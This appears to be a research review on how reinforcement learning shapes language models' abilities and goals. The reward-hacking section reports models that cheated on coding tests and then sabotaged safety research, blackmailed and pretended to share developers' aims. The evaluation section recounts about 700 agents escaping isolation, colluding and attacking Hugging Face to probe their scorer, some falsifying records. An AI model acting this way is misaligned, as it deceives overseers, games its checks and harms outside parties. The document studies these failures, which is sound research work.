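The narrowing still appears in 2026 research. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop would match one more missed problem on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence by itself. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the same view, concluding that this kind of training changes the model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

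Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new. Training often samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

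Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during this training, though more problems went from solved to unsolved. Training only on problems with no success among the eight samples raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Still, 256 failures don't prove that the starting model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

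*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the starting model did not solve even with extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. But pass@256 fell during the later passes in Chen's experiment, so longer training alone is evidently not enough.

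The choice of training problems may matter more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small networks on synthetic arithmetic stories that needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it consistently raised pass@128 when the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining but few enough that the starting model sometimes succeeded. *h1* (2025) similarly reports that training on a curriculum of longer problems improved a model even at pass@128, while training on the standard problems did not.

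Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the pretraining data to test whether networks could learn to solve problems set in an unfamiliar kind of story. Every network got the same reinforcement learning on such stories. The networks failed when simple two-operation examples of the story made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When the examples made up 1%, networks learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations, which pretraining alone could not teach them.

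### From single steps to whole procedures

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. A small network learns rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then has to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and earns a reward only if that letter is right. The harder strings take too many single steps to fit within the limit.

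On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because these often contained invalid steps that happened not to make the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failures than in successes.

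The merged steps appeared only when the pretraining data contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. Data with a similar number of shortening steps but fewer consecutive ones did not produce them reliably. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies components that reinforcement learning combines into procedures. They found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, where the model also used a shortcut that its training had never required.

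Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a pretrained model may often get each step of a task right and still almost never complete the task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million tries, so it has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time.

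This also suggests why the training problems have to be hard ones that the model can already solve occasionally. The model would almost never complete the 20-step task during training, so there would be almost no successes to reward. It completes a five-step task 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Once its steps are more reliable, it can learn from longer tasks too.

### Agents that use tools

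Agents should benefit most from this process because their tasks take many steps. Yue and colleagues suggested that practice over many turns in an environment might take models past the limit they found. But the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) says that the limits of base models "remain largely unbreached".

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant to answer questions by searching a set of documents. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert searches, using the same 200 questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 tries.

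| Test problems | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, where the second depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues read the last row as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but the margin is small. Reinforcement learning gained five of these problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Imitation changed the mathematics score by five problems without any mathematics training, which also suggests that differences of this size may be noise. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning and imitation differ, since nine problems in that row were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation.

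*KARL* (2026) reports a larger difference for another search agent, whose best result in two tries after training beat its starting model's best in 16. But 16 tries is a small number for this comparison, because starting models have sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that on four kinds of task, including programming and database queries, agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead as the number of tries grew. Limiting the number of turns shrank or eliminated their lead, which suggests that the training hadn't simply improved every decision.

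One test put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in identical situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a navigation game. When the previous step was a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After a mistake, the trained version finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. Its main advantage was recovering from errors and continuing over long runs.

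The model's probabilities are consistent with this account. On tasks in a computer terminal, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own. But for complete successful runs, the trained model's log-probability was about 228 higher than the starting model's, a probability ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹. That ratio exaggerates the change in behavior because it includes the wording of the agent's reasoning, and many wordings could accompany the same actions.

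Continuing after a mistake depends partly on ability and partly on a tendency to keep going. So even if pretraining supplies most of the individual steps, reinforcement learning can change how an agent tends to act. The studies of tool use don't show what the agent would persist at without an assigned task.

### When cheating earns the reward

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in production coding environments that the researchers knew were vulnerable to it. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved elsewhere. They sabotaged AI safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When a prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable,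 the models still cheated, but this did not lead to the same misconduct elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny replicated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so an honest solution would fail, and gave it a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. These models also behaved worse in tests that gave them a chance, for example, to blackmail someone or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes did not behave worse, and neither did models that cheated after a prompt had told them that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

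Both sides of the argument about goals can cite this result as support. The models learned to cheat during agent training, and only when the scoring was flawed. But training rewarded them only for passing tests, not for framing a colleague. The persona selection model would explain this the same way it explains the effect of insecure code. On that account, the models already associated cheating with bad intentions, and the prompt weakened that association by giving an innocent reason to cheat.

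The effect of the prompt does not prove that the association came from pretraining. The prompt is part of the agent training, and the Llama model had already been post-trained, which could have taught it that cheating is bad. A more direct test would change the association before applying the same reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny also trained the Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had not seen the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models' five runs. The documents had already made it somewhat worse on the blackmail test before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained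 when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions adopted those positions after learning to cheat, as intended. Earlier training can therefore influence what a model learns from later rewards. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding a new association is easier than overriding an old one. That would be consistent with the old association coming from pretraining, but they added only 200 million tokens of documents to a finished assistant, and a larger or earlier intervention might have overridden it.

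The permissive prompt's effect varies between studies. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in another replication. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), its effect was even stronger than in the original study. Two Qwen models that were rewarded for cheating did so almost every time when their training prompt included a hint about the loophole, and almost stopped when the hint was absent. The paper concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and had not become a general habit.

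### Agents that study their own evaluation

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model increasingly mentioned being tested during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. Every checkpoint in such a run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the increase must come from the run itself. The idea may still have come from pretraining text, which contains many discussions of AI tests, and reinforcement learning may have made a rare line of thought common. A model may also mention tests more often just because it writes longer reasoning or because it now states what it had already noticed.

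In a more serious case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

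This looks like the behavior of an agent that cares about its score, one of the motivations that Mallen expects reward to favor. But some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have little reason to do that. Loyalty to a group is common in human writing, so an agent could have learned it in pretraining. It could also have learned from rewards to keep working on any obstacle to a passing score, including one it shared with other agents.

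The evidence about motives is also limited. METR inferred them from the agents' messages and written reasoning. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long records, though it calls them often unreliable. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it could not establish when the behavior first appeared.

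The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. An answer would help developers, but it would not settle whether pretraining was also a cause. If removing a run removed the behavior, that run would be a necessary cause, but pretraining could be one too. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to a different pretrained model.

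### Following values through training

Comparing saved versions of a model can at least show when its values change. *Value Drifts* (2025) does this by estimating the probability that a model supports, opposes or stays neutral on topics such as immigration. It measures how much each probability changes over a stage of training, and the drift time, which is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability nears its maximum or minimum. If the probability of supporting a policy rose from 30% to 60% and leveled off after 200 of 1,000 steps, the change would be 30 points and the drift time 0.2. A short drift time would mean that most of the stage had little further effect on that value.

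Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared how well different kinds of training remove an existing preference. They first trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give different proportions of typically Democratic and typically Republican survey answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to the middle. Preference training on an even mixture left them close to where they had started. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could bring certain copies back to the middle.

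Liu and colleagues suggest a reason. Their reinforcement learning method compares several answers the model gives to the same question. If nearly all of them are the same, their rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. This is related to the finding in RL's Razor that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point, although here it preserved a bias the researchers were trying to remove.

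Earlier training also affected how firmly a model held its preference, so two models that give the same answers can differ in how easily their answers change. After two stages of training, some copies of the model favored Republican answers. Trying to override that preference while the model was in use changed 2% of answers in copies whose first stage had also favored Republican answers, and 10% in copies whose first stage had been neutral.

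These results suggest that reinforcement learning does not easily replace an established preference, but that preference came from supervised fine-tuning, not pretraining. Liu and colleagues also measured multiple-choice opinions, which are very different from the outcomes an agent pursues. No published study seems to track an agent's goals from the pretrained model through successive stages of reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

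### The missing experiment

To find out whether agent training replaces pretrained goals, researchers would need to vary both the goals and the amount of agent training. They could pretrain several versions of one model on text that portrays AI systems with different aims, as Tice and colleagues did. They could then train each version on the same agent tasks, in amounts ranging from none to far more than usual, and check after each amount which outcomes the agents steered toward in unfamiliar situations.

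The experiment would measure how the difference between the versions changes as agent training increases. If the difference stays the same, pretraining still determines the measured goals. If it shrinks toward zero, agent training has replaced those goals. The difference might also grow if the versions generalize differently from the same rewards, as Jose and Stastny's models did after learning different associations. The experiment would need to vary the number of tasks on which the goals earn different rewards, since only those tasks can favor one goal over another.

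Earlier studies have done parts of this experiment. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used it but did not vary the amount. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning data, but only to study arithmetic. Combining these designs to study goals would be expensive, because it would take many training runs with models large enough to work as agents. No one seems to have published such an experiment, even at a small scale.
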